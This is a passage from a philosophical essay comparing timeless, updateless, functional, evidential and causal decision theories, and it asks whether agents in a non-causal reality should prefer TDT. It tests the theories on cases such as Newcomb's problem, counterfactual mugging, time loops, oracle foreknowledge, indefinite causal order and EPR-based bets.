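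Van't Hoff answers that forward-looking counterfactuals aren't an arbitrary choice, since they correspond to an important physical regularity. But a TDT agent also bases its counterfactuals on a regularity, namely that a program gives the same output wherever it runs on the same input. The entropy account explains why one set of counterfactuals runs forward, but not why a rational agent should use only that set.

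TDT's defenders think the payoffs settle the matter. They ask why CDT and CFDT agents call their choice rational when these agents can work out in advance that they will end up poorer.

Causal theorists, including Gibbard, Harper and Lewis, reply that the two groups had different opportunities. Nearly all the one-boxers had $1,001,000 available to them, and nearly all the two-boxers had only $1,000. Whatever the opaque box held, taking both boxes paid $1,000 more. In the insurance table, likewise, policyholders die younger on average, but buying the policy was still a good idea because it helped people with and without asthma.

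A TDT agent can't dismiss this reasoning, because it chews gum even though most people who chew gum die. A simple comparison of winners and losers would count against TDT in that case. Its defenders need a better test, in which agents get their decision procedures at random so that the groups start with the same genes and the same luck. The results for Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, and for Yudkowsky's ice cream problem, in which a random soda determines who gets the million, would be:

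| Procedure | Average in the ice cream problem | Average in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| CDT or CFDT | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| TDT | $501,000 | $990,000 |

Only TDT agents do as well as anyone in both problems. The groups differ only in how they decide, so differences in background can't explain this result.

The causal theorist can accept the table but say that it compares procedures rather than acts. It shows which procedure an agent should want to have before the predictor examines it, and CDT agents already agree that becoming a one-boxer is worthwhile then. Once the boxes are closed, the question is which to take. If a friend could see into the opaque box but couldn't speak to you, she would hope that you take both, whatever she saw. A defender of TDT will answer that an agent who would do as this friend hopes nearly always finds the opaque box empty,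 and that before the prediction the friend would have hoped you were a one-boxer.

Causal theorists also point out that any procedure can lose money if someone decides to punish it. If a billionaire fined everyone who used TDT, its users would be poorer, but nobody would call them irrational for that. Yudkowsky answers by considering only problems in which the payoff depends on what the agent decides, or would decide, and not on how it reaches the decision. This condition excludes the billionaire's fine but allows Newcomb's problem, where the predictor pays anyone it predicts will take one box, whatever their reasons. But a causal theorist will say that the agent has no more control today over yesterday's prediction than over the fine. Anyone who treats Newcomb's problem as a fair test must already think that an agent should choose as though it could determine what somebody predicted about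 it.

A CFDT agent therefore doesn't have to conclude from the argument from wealth that taking both boxes after the forecast is a mistake. The causal theorist's reply is equally unlikely to persuade a TDT agent, because it depends on judging a choice with the contents of the box held fixed.

Both arguments work the same way whether or not causation is fundamental. The entropy account could even help a TDT agent in a world without causes. Such an agent needs reasons to think that the forecast determines what goes into the box and that choosing vanilla ice cream would not change the soda it drank earlier, and forward-looking counterfactuals would provide them.

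## The case for a decision theory with no causal ingredient

The view that nothing causes anything is an awkward reason to replace CDT with TDT. Yudkowsky describes TDT as "an extension of causal decision networks", and most of the arrows in its graphs connect one physical thing to another. If nothing in the world corresponds to those arrows, a theory without them seems a better default, meaning the theory an agent ought to use.

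EDT uses no causal notions, which Schwarz counts among its advantages in the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Two propositions A and B are probabilistically independent if Cr(A) = Cr(A & B) / Cr(B), where Cr is the agent's confidence. This means that learning B would not change the agent's confidence in A. Causal independence has no equally clear definition. Schwarz adds that it would be nice to keep causal notions out of a model of rational choice.

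UDT is the other candidate, and its inventor, Wei Dai, put the case for leaving causation out to Yudkowsky directly.

### Yudkowsky and Dai on causation

Their exchange was around the start of December 2012, in the comments on *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn’t*, a LessWrong post about how philosophers are trained to think. Yudkowsky's paper on TDT was two years old by then, and Dai had proposed UDT in 2009.

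Ilya Shpitser, a specialist in causal inference, had argued in the same thread that probabilities alone don't make a causal model. If a influences b and b influences c, the statistics fit a graph with both arrows reversed just as well. He held that a graph is causal only if it also implies what would happen if someone intervened, and that stating this requires do() or something like it.

Yudkowsky refused to treat do() as basic, writing that "our universe does not contain any do() operations", only particles and fields. An experimenter who assigns treatments by tossing a coin connects a random event to one variable, and everything that follows is ordinary physics in our own universe. But he thought causation was real, because what happens in each small region depends on what happened nearby a moment earlier. He had not reduced causation to anything simpler, and he regarded it as a special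 case of logical relations.

Yudkowsky, who invented TDT, therefore rejected the premise that reality is non-causal. The LessWrong claim can still hold as a conditional, that TDT would be the default for intelligent agents if reality were non-causal, but he didn't design the theory for such a world.

Dai asked why decision theorists should care about causation if it is only one kind of logical relation and they already have theories that handle logical relations in general. Yudkowsky answered that he was "trying to think like reality". He thought we need to explain why the known universe has a causal structure when it might have been full of Time-Turners (devices in the Harry Potter books that send people back a few hours). Dai replied that plenty of other facts need explaining too, such as why space has three dimensions and why the laws of physics never turn two different states into the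 same later state, but nobody builds these facts into a theory of choice. He wanted a "causality-agnostic" theory that would work in universes with or without Time-Turners.

I think Dai is right that a theory of choice needs no causal ingredient. An agent deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know that rain makes people wet and that umbrellas fit through doors, and both facts can go into its description of the world.

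Leaving causation out may still take much more computation. A commenter called Benya described how to make predictions without a causal graph in a universe made of a grid of cells that follow a simple rule. You start with a probability distribution over the state of every cell at every time, condition on the rule, and then condition on whatever you know about the edges of the grid. This gives every prediction you could want, but Benya called it extraordinarily inefficient. Shpitser agreed that nothing at the level of the cells corresponds to do(), but thought do() becomes useful once we describe the grid coarsely enough to see agents pushing things around. An agent with limited computing power might therefore need causal graphs as a shortcut, even if the right theory of choice doesn't include them.

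### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being a program S that takes an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns an output Y. Any larger program that calls S on X will receive Y and continue accordingly. The choice of Y also affects programs that never call S but use a different routine that always gives the same output as S.

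Dai treats the physical universe as one of these larger programs, with S running somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program its universe is, so it considers several:

1. List the programs P1, P2, P3 and so on that the universe might be, and assign a value to each way they could run.
2. On receiving X, look for every place in these programs where S, or something equivalent to it, runs on X.
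3. For each possible output Y, estimate how the programs would run if S returned Y on X.
4. Weight the value of each result by its probability, add up the results, and return the output with the highest total.

The total for an output is:

W(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

Here E is a complete history of how all the listed programs run, P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y on X, and U(E) is its value.

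The procedure doesn't need a causal graph. The agent has to know what the universe's program does, but that program can include Time-Turners. Dai also allows for universes that no computer could run, which the agent can treat as mathematical objects with S embedded in them.

An ordinary agent uses an observation to rule out possibilities. Dai's agent keeps every program on its list and uses the observation only to work out where its output will have effects, which is why the theory became known as "updateless". In most situations the two methods give the same answer. Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white, and someone draws them one at a time while the agent states the probability that the next ball is red. After seeing one red ball, an ordinary agent says 4/9. An updateless agent considers every order the balls could come out in, but it receives the input "red" only in the orders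 that begin with a red ball. The second ball is also red in 4/9 of those, so 4/9 is the best output for that input if the scoring rewards accurate probabilities.

### Counterfactual mugging

The methods give different answers when somebody in one possible situation responds to what the agent would do in another. The earlier example in which UDT and TDT differ comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A predictor called Omega asks for $100 if a coin lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000 to people it expects would have paid on tails.

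Suppose that the coin has landed tails and that Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time. The input "tails" now matters to a UDT agent in two places, because Omega asks for the money in one and predicts the agent's answer in the other:

- Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × 0.99 × $10,000 = $4,900
- Refuse: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50

It pays, and would do so for any accuracy above 50.5%, whereas a TDT agent that has updated on seeing tails refuses.

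LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes TDT's answer as apparently undefined, and reports that Yudkowsky argued for paying if the game will recur. A CDT agent could then pay too, because paying now would help it in later rounds. Nesov rules this out by specifying that the offer is never repeated. He also stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all quantum branches, so the agent can't assume that many other versions of it are collecting $10,000. An agent that pays therefore gives up money for a possibility it knows didn't happen.

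A commenter on Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, which pays $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega and nothing to people who would have paid. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that it will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, and that both predict perfectly:

- Pay Omega if asked: (1 − p) × $4,950
- Refuse Omega if asked: p × $10,000

Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. Once Omega appears, an agent that updates can ignore No-mega, but a UDT agent's choice still depends partly on how likely it once was to meet a predictor other than Omega. Another commenter replied that Omega is much more likely to appear alone than with No-mega watching. This is reasonable, but it still requires a UDT agent to have sensible initial probabilities for predictors it will never meet.

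UDT's advantage in this game has little to do with leaving out causation. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the AI researcher Paul Christiano treats whether to update and whether to reason causally as separate questions. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) also separates them and gets six theories. One of its test cases is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which the predictor supplies the million if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing the money.

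| | Transparent boxes, million visible | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | defect |
| FDT with updating | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, a theory's answer depends on whether it updates on what it sees. An updateless CDT agent takes one box because it chooses a general policy, and that policy influences the prediction. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the answer depends on whether the theory relies on physical causation. So an argument from a non-causal reality might give an agent a reason to cooperate with its twin, but the agent would need a different reason to stop updating.

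### Evidence in place of causes

EDT agents cooperate with their twins without using any causal concept. The gum case is a problem for them because EDT seems to advise against chewing.

Christiano, in *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, argues that EDT can recover the useful part of causal reasoning. A causal diagram implies statistical facts about which variables are still informative about which others once we know the rest. He thinks these facts are all that matters about causation for making decisions. If an agent's beliefs fit such a diagram, and it takes into account everything that influences its decision, then the agent learns nothing more from its choice about anything upstream, so conditioning on an act gives the same result as intervening on it.

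Philosophers call this kind of reply the "tickle" defence when they apply it to cases like the gum. Suppose that the gene makes people chew only by giving them a craving, which 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers feel, and that half the population carries the gene. An agent that notices a craving has already had the bad news. It is 90% likely to be a carrier whether or not it goes on to chew. With Yudkowsky's death rates, the risks are:

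| | Chew | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent feels the craving | 80.9% | 90.2% |
| Agent doesn't feel it | 16.1% | 19.8% |

An EDT agent chews in both cases.

The defence works only if the agent can detect whatever is influencing it. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that an agent can't condition on influences it has no introspective access to. In Yudkowsky's ice cream problem, for example, the soda affects the volunteers unconsciously. A defender of EDT might answer that the statistics come from people who chose by taste, and that a craving would not sway an agent that chooses by calculating expected payoffs, so its choice would be no evidence about the soda. That is plausible unless the craving can affect the calculation, perhaps by making some steps of an argument seem more convincing than others. In that case, the correlation remains and the EDT agent eats chocolate.

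Commenters also raised Shpitser's point that the same statistics fit A → B → C and A ← B ← C, so it is unclear how an EDT agent would know which way the arrows run. The reply was that the agent's own decision belongs in the diagram. The decision is evidence about C in decision → A → B → C, but not in decision → A ← B ← C. The agent can therefore learn something about the arrows' direction from what its decisions are evidence for, which is close to Fernandes's account of causation.

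Christiano suspects that people developed the concept of causation to make and understand decisions, and that we can define a correct decision without treating causation as a basic feature of reality. He is therefore willing to stretch the concept. If two identical agents face the same choice, an EDT agent can say that the logical fact about what they decide "causes" both acts. He thinks this treatment extends in an obvious way to universes with very different laws. An agent in a non-causal reality could follow his advice without first determining what its physics contains, as long as its evidence had stable patterns.

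### Price on causal belief

Christiano keeps causal diagrams as a summary of the evidence. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, Price (2011) treats the link to evidence as part of what causation is.

Price begins with an example about chance. Suppose that a coin is fair, but a crystal ball you have good reason to trust shows it landing heads. David Lewis thought that your confidence in a result should normally match its known chance, but he allowed an exception for evidence of this kind, so you may be nearly certain of heads. Price argues that this exception is hard to reconcile with Lewis's support for CDT. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has equally good evidence about what the opaque box will turn out to contain if it takes only that box, and Lewis's theory requires it to ignore this evidence.

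The philosopher Ned Hall proposed removing the exception for chance. If the crystal ball is reliable, we should say that the coin's chances are peculiar rather than that a rational person ignores them. Price proposes the same for causation. He defines a causal belief as one that rationally constrains how probable the agent should think each outcome is, given each act. If the agent has good evidence that the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if it takes one box and 1% likely if it takes two, its causal beliefs should agree with those figures. CDT's calculation then gives the same totals as EDT's and favours taking one box.

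Price recommends one-boxing only in the most "supernatural" versions of Newcomb's problem. In more realistic cases he agrees with the causal theorists, and he thinks EDT agents should too.

Price expects critics to complain that he has changed the meaning of "cause", and they have a point. A two-boxer can say that the money is either there or not, whatever anyone chooses, without using the word. Price has also argued that CDT has trouble when agents have foreknowledge, meaning knowledge caused by the future events it concerns. Gallow replies in *Decision and foreknowledge* that such cases pose no new threat to CDT, because the real problems among them are old ones in a new form.

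Price's view is useful to anyone who denies that physics contains causes. Whether an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem depends on its evidence, so removing causation from the fundamental laws affects that choice only if it changes the evidence. An eliminativist could drop the word "cause" from Price's account and be left with evidential decision theory (EDT).

### When a computation returns something else

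Like TDT agents, UDT and FDT agents have to consider impossible outputs of their own computation, and in standard logic anything follows from an impossible supposition. If S will refuse to pay Omega, then "if S pays, Omega is generous" and "if S pays, Omega is not generous" are both true.

People seem able to reason about impossible suppositions. We can describe how internet encryption would fail if the mathematical problems it relies on were easy to solve, and the description would still seem right after someone proved that those problems are hard. Dai leaves such reasoning to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and calls building one an open problem.

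Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, try to fill the gap first with graphs like Yudkowsky's. To draw one, an agent has to recognise its own algorithm in other systems, even if somebody has rewritten it in another programming language or disguised it. It also has to deal with partial matches. Suppose that an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. With the smaller payoffs used earlier (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, 3 and 0 if the moves differ), the totals are:

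- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The agent should cooperate, but it needs a way to derive the 80% figure from a description of the opponent's program. It also needs to know how changing one logical node affects others, such as the nodes of other agents that rely on an imperfect model of it. Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for either.

Their other attempt uses no graph. The environment is itself a program that contains the agent. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action leads to each one, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. Against an exact twin, it finds no proof that either move leads to a payoff of 3. It then proves that cooperating leads to a payoff of 2, and cooperates. The agent doesn't have to locate its copies, because a proof about the environment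 covers every place where its algorithm runs. This comes close to the causality-agnostic theory that Dai wanted.

The method can go wrong when an agent uses it to assess a different program. Suppose a program always chooses Low from the options High, Medium and Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. The agent can prove that the program doesn't choose Medium, and therefore also that the program gets 3 if it chooses Medium, since anything follows from a false supposition. If the search considers Medium before High, it will return Medium as the best choice.

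Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent using the method on itself avoids this problem. If it could prove that it wouldn't take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. It would then take the action, contradicting the first proof, unless it had already found another action that really does lead to the best outcome. But the agent would need unlimited computing power to know whether a proof exists, and the method doesn't cover cases where the agent can only assign probabilities to outcomes.

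Adding probabilities is difficult because an output that the computation never returns has probability zero, and an ordinary conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. EDT has the same trouble with an act that the agent is certain not to perform. Commenters on Christiano's post suggest giving every act a small chance of happening at random and letting that chance shrink towards zero. This works well enough for an agent deciding alone whether to take an umbrella. It works less well for an agent with a twin, because random errors in one copy need not match those in the other. An agent almost certain to defect would treat its own cooperation as an error, and would have no reason to expect its twin to make the same error.

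MacDermott and colleagues also object that an FDT agent can't find out what it needs to know. An EDT agent can estimate its probabilities by watching similar agents. A CDT agent could in principle run an experiment that assigns acts at random. An FDT agent needs to know what would happen if every copy of its program behaved differently, and MacDermott and colleagues could not say how any observation or experiment would reveal this. They suggest that FDT needs a formal theory of logical causality. Updateless EDT avoids this problem, and they consider it "probably an adequate substitute for FDT".

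One commenter on Christiano's post instead favours infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent works with sets of probability distributions rather than a single one. According to the commenter, such agents learn to behave optimally in repeated counterfactual mugging, while standard learning agents fail because their hypotheses assume a particular causal structure.

### Whether TDT needs causes

The formulas that MacDermott and colleagues give for FDT and updateless EDT differ in one symbol. Let D be the agent's policy and E[U] the expected value:

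FDT: E[U | do(D)]

Updateless EDT: E[U | D]

In Yudkowsky's graphs, conditioning on the agent's logical node gives the same result as intervening on it, because no arrows lead into that node. Christiano describes his own treatment of causation as essentially the same as the one in Yudkowsky's paper. If he is right, a TDT agent could treat every arrow as a summary of its evidence, and the theory would need no causes.

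But computations often depend on other computations. Suppose an agent's choice between two identical envelopes depends partly on whether the millionth digit of π is even, and a stranger will give the agent $1,000,000 if it is. The choice is then evidence about the digit, just as chewing gum is evidence about the gene in the gum case. An agent that conditions on its output may pick an envelope because doing so is evidence that the digit is even, unless it can inspect the step of its reasoning that involves π and so use the tickle defence. An agent that uses do() cuts the arrow from the digit to its choice and is indifferent between the envelopes. To cut that arrow, it has to treat the digit as logically prior to its choice, so it needs an account of logical order even if there are no causes in physics.

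## What the theories advise where causal order fails

If timeless decision theory is the natural choice for agents in a non-causal reality, it should give good advice where cause and effect have no clear order. It should also give better advice there than evidential decision theory, which agents can already use without relying on causation.

### Time loops

In the LessWrong exchange, closed time loops came up as one way reality could be non-causal, and the sceptic replied that our universe doesn't seem to be like that. This reply doesn't address the conditional claim about what agents should do if reality is non-causal.

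TDT's graphs allow no loops. Yudkowsky attributes apparent loops, such as employment and inflation affecting each other, to variables that are too coarse. Once we split a year into separate decisions to hire, fire and change prices, each affects only later ones. A real loop would need two events that each lie in the other's future. He thinks current physics forbids this unless somebody builds a time machine, and he concedes in a footnote that he would then need to revise this section of his essay.

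Suppose somebody builds a device that sends a card one hour into the past. At noon you receive a sealed envelope holding the card that you will send at one o'clock. You will get $10 if the card is red and $1 if it is blue.

An EDT agent posts red, because red is better news. A CDT agent that accepts backward causation also posts red, because posting the card causes its colour at noon. A TDT agent does the same. Its graph has an arrow that points back in time, but it has no loop, because no arrow returns to the decision. A CFDT agent has no reason to prefer either colour, because it uses only forward-looking counterfactuals and treats the contents of the envelope as settled. Van’t Hoff sets such cases aside because judgements about affecting the past are not central to how we assess strategies. That may be enough to answer Cartwright, whose examples are swamps and insurance policies, but it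 doesn't help an agent that can affect the past.

If you open the envelope before you post the card, you might find a blue card inside. That card influences your choice and your choice determines the card, so neither a TDT agent nor a CDT agent that relies on causal graphs can represent the situation. EDT gives no answer either, because you are certain that you won't post red. A UDT agent would have chosen a policy before seeing anything. With the policy "post red whatever arrives", the only consistent history is one in which a red card arrives. The loop therefore gives some support to UDT and none to TDT.

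### News from the future

Information can also reach the past without a complete loop. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow imagines that future events cause an oracle's statements about them. Santa has wrapped a toy for you and a lump of coal for your sister, or the other way round. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of the gifts, and the oracle tells you that the gift you put it on will contain the toy.

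An EDT agent puts the sticker on its own gift, because that would be conclusive evidence that it has the toy. If it valued the toy at $100, it would pay $90 to be allowed to do this. A CDT agent is indifferent because the sticker doesn't move the toy, and a CFDT agent is also indifferent because Santa has already wrapped the gifts. Gallow sides with CDT. A friend who could see inside the gifts would think the $90 bought nothing, whichever gift held the toy.

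TDT's answer depends on a detail that Yudkowsky left open. A TDT agent updates on what the oracle tells it, and afterwards its own output is correlated with the location of the toy, although no arrow joins them. The agent puts the sticker on its own gift if setting the output works like learning it, but is indifferent if setting the output must leave the toy where it is. In Yudkowsky's Newcomb and gum cases, the agent hasn't observed anything that depends on its choice, so both readings give the same advice. Under a theory that Christopher Hitchcock has proposed, the agent supposes the act before it takes the oracle's news into account, and it puts the sticker on its own gift.

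In a higher-stakes case, a prince is about to send a pauper into battle. Armour would raise the pauper's chance of survival from 10% to 90%, but it costs the pauper's life savings. The oracle says that the pauper will survive. Let survival be worth 10 and the savings 1. An EDT agent values buying the armour at 10 and going without at 11, so it fights without armour.

A CDT agent's answer depends on c, its probability that it will buy the armour:

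- Buy: 9 + c
- Don't buy: 11 − 9c

Buying is better if c is above 20%. If the agent is going to wear armour, the oracle foresaw somebody surviving in armour, which is little evidence of how the agent would have done without it. Gallow considers this reasoning correct about what each act would achieve, though he dislikes advice that changes with the agent's prediction of its own choice. He points out that CDT's advice can change in this way even without an oracle. In a case from Gibbard and Harper, Death waits for you in whichever of two cities he predicted you would visit, and as you become surer of going to one, CDT increasingly favours the other. This supports his claim that foreknowledge creates no new problem for CDT, but the instability of its advice remains a problem.

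Foreknowledge does create a problem for CFDT. Suppose that you can win $100 if a fair coin lands heads and lose $50 if it lands tails, and the oracle has told you that it will land tails. An agent that uses the coin's chances calculates:

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25

It recommends a bet that the agent knows they will lose. Gallow avoids this by holding fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice, including how the coin lands. An eliminativist about causation can't use that rule as it stands. The entropy account behind CFDT holds the large-scale present fixed and assigns probabilities to what follows, so it seems to give heads a probability of 50%. Van't Hoff would need some non-causal reason to hold the outcome of a future coin toss fixed.

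### When neither event comes first

The order of events can also depend on the choice. Yudkowsky describes a problem by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which the predictor either has already filled the opaque box, based on a forecast, or will fill it after watching you choose. A second predictor, which is never wrong, tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor has yet to act, or you will take one box and it has already acted.

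EDT and TDT both recommend taking one box, which brings $1,000,000. A CDT agent that expects to take both boxes thinks its choice will still affect the money, so it should take one. Once it expects to take one, it thinks the money is already in place, so it should take both. If q is its probability of taking both boxes, the expected gain from taking one box instead of two is q × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the agent is indifferent only when it is 99.9% sure it will take one. CFDT has the same difficulty. But all of this trouble arises because the agent doesn't know when the predictor acts, even though there is a fact about it.

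Some physicists have described situations in which there may be no fact about which of two events comes first. In *Quantum correlations with no causal order* (2012), Ognyan Oreshkov, Fabio Costa and Časlav Brukner imagine Alice and Bob, each in a closed laboratory. A particle enters each laboratory once, the occupant does something to it, and it leaves. Alice and Bob each get a random bit, and a third random bit determines whether Bob must guess Alice's bit or Alice must guess Bob's.

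If Alice acts first, she can send her bit to Bob on the particle, so he always guesses correctly when it is his turn. When it is her turn, she can only guess at random:

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%

The limit is the same if Bob acts first, and choosing the order by coin toss doesn't raise it. Oreshkov, Costa and Brukner kept ordinary quantum mechanics inside each laboratory but dropped the assumption that the laboratories act in a definite order. Their formalism allows a success rate of (2 + √2)/4, or about 85%.

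Suppose each win pays the players $100. The formalism gives a probability of winning for anything they might do in their laboratories, so an EDT agent can compare a procedure worth $85 with one worth $75. EDT handles this case most easily because it needs only probabilities. A CDT agent can use the same probabilities if it takes them to describe what would happen if the players acted in those ways. CFDT gives no clear answer, because it holds the present fixed and evaluates what follows, and nothing settles whether Bob's act is already in the past when Alice chooses. A TDT agent would have to draw a causal arrow between the laboratories without knowing its direction. Its logical node doesn't help, since the random bits are not outputs of a computation that the players share.

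Nobody has won this game in a laboratory, as far as the published experiments up to 2025 show. Physicists have built the quantum switch, in which a photon passes through two devices in a superposition of both orders. The switch can't beat 75% in the guessing game, but it can violate a different inequality that also involves entanglement with a distant party. Carla Richter and colleagues tested this in *Towards an experimental device-independent verification of indefinite causal order* (2025). They measured 1.8328, which is 18 standard deviations above the maximum of 1.75 that a definite order would allow, although the experiment left loopholes. Zixuan Liu and Giulio Chiribella proved in 2025 that quantum processes without a definite order also have limits, generally below a perfect score.

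Undefined causal order is therefore a serious possibility in physics, but causes would still exist. Alice and Bob still influence each other, and events within each laboratory still happen in an ordinary order.

### Bets on entangled particles

Entanglement can also challenge causal reasoning when the order of events is clear. Arif Ahmed and Adam Caulton argued this in *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014). In a simple version of the EPR experiment, two particles fly apart to separate detectors, each with three settings and two possible readings. The readings always agree when the detectors have the same setting, and agree 25% of the time when the settings differ.

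One explanation for the perfect agreement is that the particles carry matching instructions that give an answer for each setting. There are three settings but only two possible answers, so any set of instructions must give the same answer for at least two settings. At least one of the three pairs of different settings will therefore produce agreement. If the agent holds the instructions fixed whichever pair it picks, its probabilities of agreement for the three pairs must add up to at least 100%, so at least one of them must be a third or more.

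Suppose that a $1 ticket lets you pick two different settings and pays $3.50 if the readings agree:

- Value if agreement has a probability of 1/3: $1.17
- Value at the observed rate of 25%: $0.875

A CDT agent that believes these instructions exist and that its choice doesn't affect them buys a ticket that loses money on average. An EDT agent bases its decision on the observed rate and refuses the ticket.

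The conflict depends on what explains the correlations. If the setting of one detector influences the reading at the other, a CDT agent can take that influence into account and refuse the ticket too. Ahmed and Caulton consider eight hypotheses and find a conflict in three. They concede that no version of the many-worlds interpretation produces one. Adam Koberinski, Lucas Dunlap and William Harper reply in *Do the EPR correlations pose a problem for causal decision theory?* (2019) that these experiments are not Newcomb problems. They think a CDT agent should take every lawlike correlation into account, whether or not it is causal. On this view the CDT agent refuses the ticket, but the theory also admits the kind of dependence that many causal theorists wanted to exclude.

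TDT does no better than CDT here. The particles don't run the agent's computation or model it, so on the hypotheses that cause problems for CDT, a TDT agent's graph has no arrow from its logical node to their instructions. The agent therefore holds the instructions fixed and buys the ticket. CFDT may avoid this result, because it holds only the large-scale present fixed and the instructions would be microscopic, but that depends on which possible worlds it counts as most similar. If Ahmed and Caulton are right, EDT has an advantage over TDT.

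### Bets on the past and the laws

Determinism doesn't remove causal order, but it makes it harder to imagine acting differently while everything earlier stays the same. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, examines two bets devised by Ahmed. In the bet on the past, you can raise your arm or keep it down, and you are certain that determinism is true. The payoffs depend on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that your arm stays down:

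| | Guaranteed to stay down | Not guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep arm down | win $1 | lose $10 |

If you raise your arm, then nothing guaranteed that it would stay down, so you lose $1. If you keep it down, determinism implies that something did guarantee it, and you win $1. An EDT agent keeps its arm down. A CDT agent reasons that it can't affect yesterday or the laws, so the probability p of the guarantee is the same for both acts:

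- Raise: 11p − 1
- Keep down: 11p − 10

Raising your arm comes out $9 ahead, and the agent knowingly takes a losing bet. Kment compares raising your arm to betting that you are not making that very bet.

In Ahmed's bet on the laws, you must assert or deny a deterministic theory L that you are confident is true, and you want only to say something true. Causal theorists usually suppose that if you had acted otherwise, the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have broken the laws. So if L is true and you assert it, then had you denied it, the miracle would have made L false and your denial true. If L is true and you deny it, then had you asserted it, the miracle would have made your assertion false. CDT therefore rates denying L at least as highly as asserting it, however strong the evidence for L. EDT recommends asserting L as long as the act isn't evidence against it.

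CFDT does better than ordinary CDT in both bets. The entropy account holds the laws fixed and lets the microscopic past differ, so a CFDT agent asserts L. The agent also keeps its arm down, because if it raised its arm, yesterday's particles would have been arranged to produce a raised arm. Kment constructs another bet to defeat counterfactuals of this kind. The payoffs are the same as in the bet on the past, but they depend on the state the universe was actually in yesterday, whatever state it would have been in had the agent acted otherwise. A CFDT agent would treat that actual state as independent of its act, raise its arm and lose $1.

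Yudkowsky doesn't discuss these bets. In his procedure, the laws don't depend on the agent's output, so a TDT agent asserts L. Its choice in the bet on the past may depend on the wording. Whether yesterday's state leads to a raised arm depends partly on what the agent's computation returns, just as whether a program halts depends on what its subroutines return. On this reading, a TDT agent should expect to lose if it sets its output to "raise", so it keeps its arm down. But someone could offer the same bet by listing every arrangement of particles that leads to a lowered arm and asking whether yesterday's arrangement was on the list. This looks like a plain fact about where the particles were, and the simplest TDT graph has no arrow to it, so the agent might raise its arm. Kment accepts something similar in his own theory, where a decision can affect one statement but not another that is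 true in exactly the same possible worlds. EDT gives the same advice whatever the wording.

### Elga's pair of bets

The philosopher Adam Elga turned Ahmed's cases into a general proof. Fusco presents this proof and responds to it in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. In Elga's two problems, you are confident that a deterministic theory D is true. In the first, the theory bet, raising your arm pays $100 if D is true and keeping it down pays $100 if D is false, so raising it seems sensible.

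The other problem has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem. Let H be the proposition that the early state of the universe was one that, according to D, leads to you raising your arm. You get $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra $1,000 if you keep your arm down. A causal theorist who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem should keep their arm down here.

Elga shows that no single way of supposing an act can support both choices. Write P_raise and P_down for the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it raises its arm or keeps it down. If it raises its arm and D is true, then H is true. If it keeps its arm down and H is true, then D is false. Keeping the arm down in the Newcomb bet, however small the extra prize, requires H to be at least as likely on that supposition as on the other. Together these give:

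P_down(not D) ≥ P_down(H) ≥ P_raise(H) ≥ P_raise(D)

But raising the arm in the theory bet requires P_raise(D) to be greater than P_down(not D), which contradicts the chain. EDT and TDT avoid the contradiction because they recommend raising the arm in both problems. On the reading of TDT just described, setting the output to "raise" makes H true if D is true.

Fusco replies that the agent's probabilities may differ between the problems by the time it acts. Suppose you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and a predictor has left $10 there if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go there. If you begin 75% sure that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. As you lean towards staying, you become surer that the money is in Hoboken, which gives you more reason to stay. Suppose instead that you have $20 in the bank if she expected you to stay, and $5 waits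 in Secaucus in any case. Going now leaves you $5 better off whatever she expected, and as you lean towards going, you become surer that she expected you to go. The same starting beliefs lead to different acts because the prizes affect what you come to believe you will do.

If somebody offers both of Elga's bets at once, Fusco adds their payoffs and treats them as one problem. When the prize for betting correctly on D is $2,000, it outweighs the $1,000 for keeping the arm down, so raising the arm can be rational. When the prize is $100, keeping the arm down pays more whatever is true. Both answers are consistent with CDT, because the combined problem has the structure of Newcomb's problem only when the prize for D is $100.

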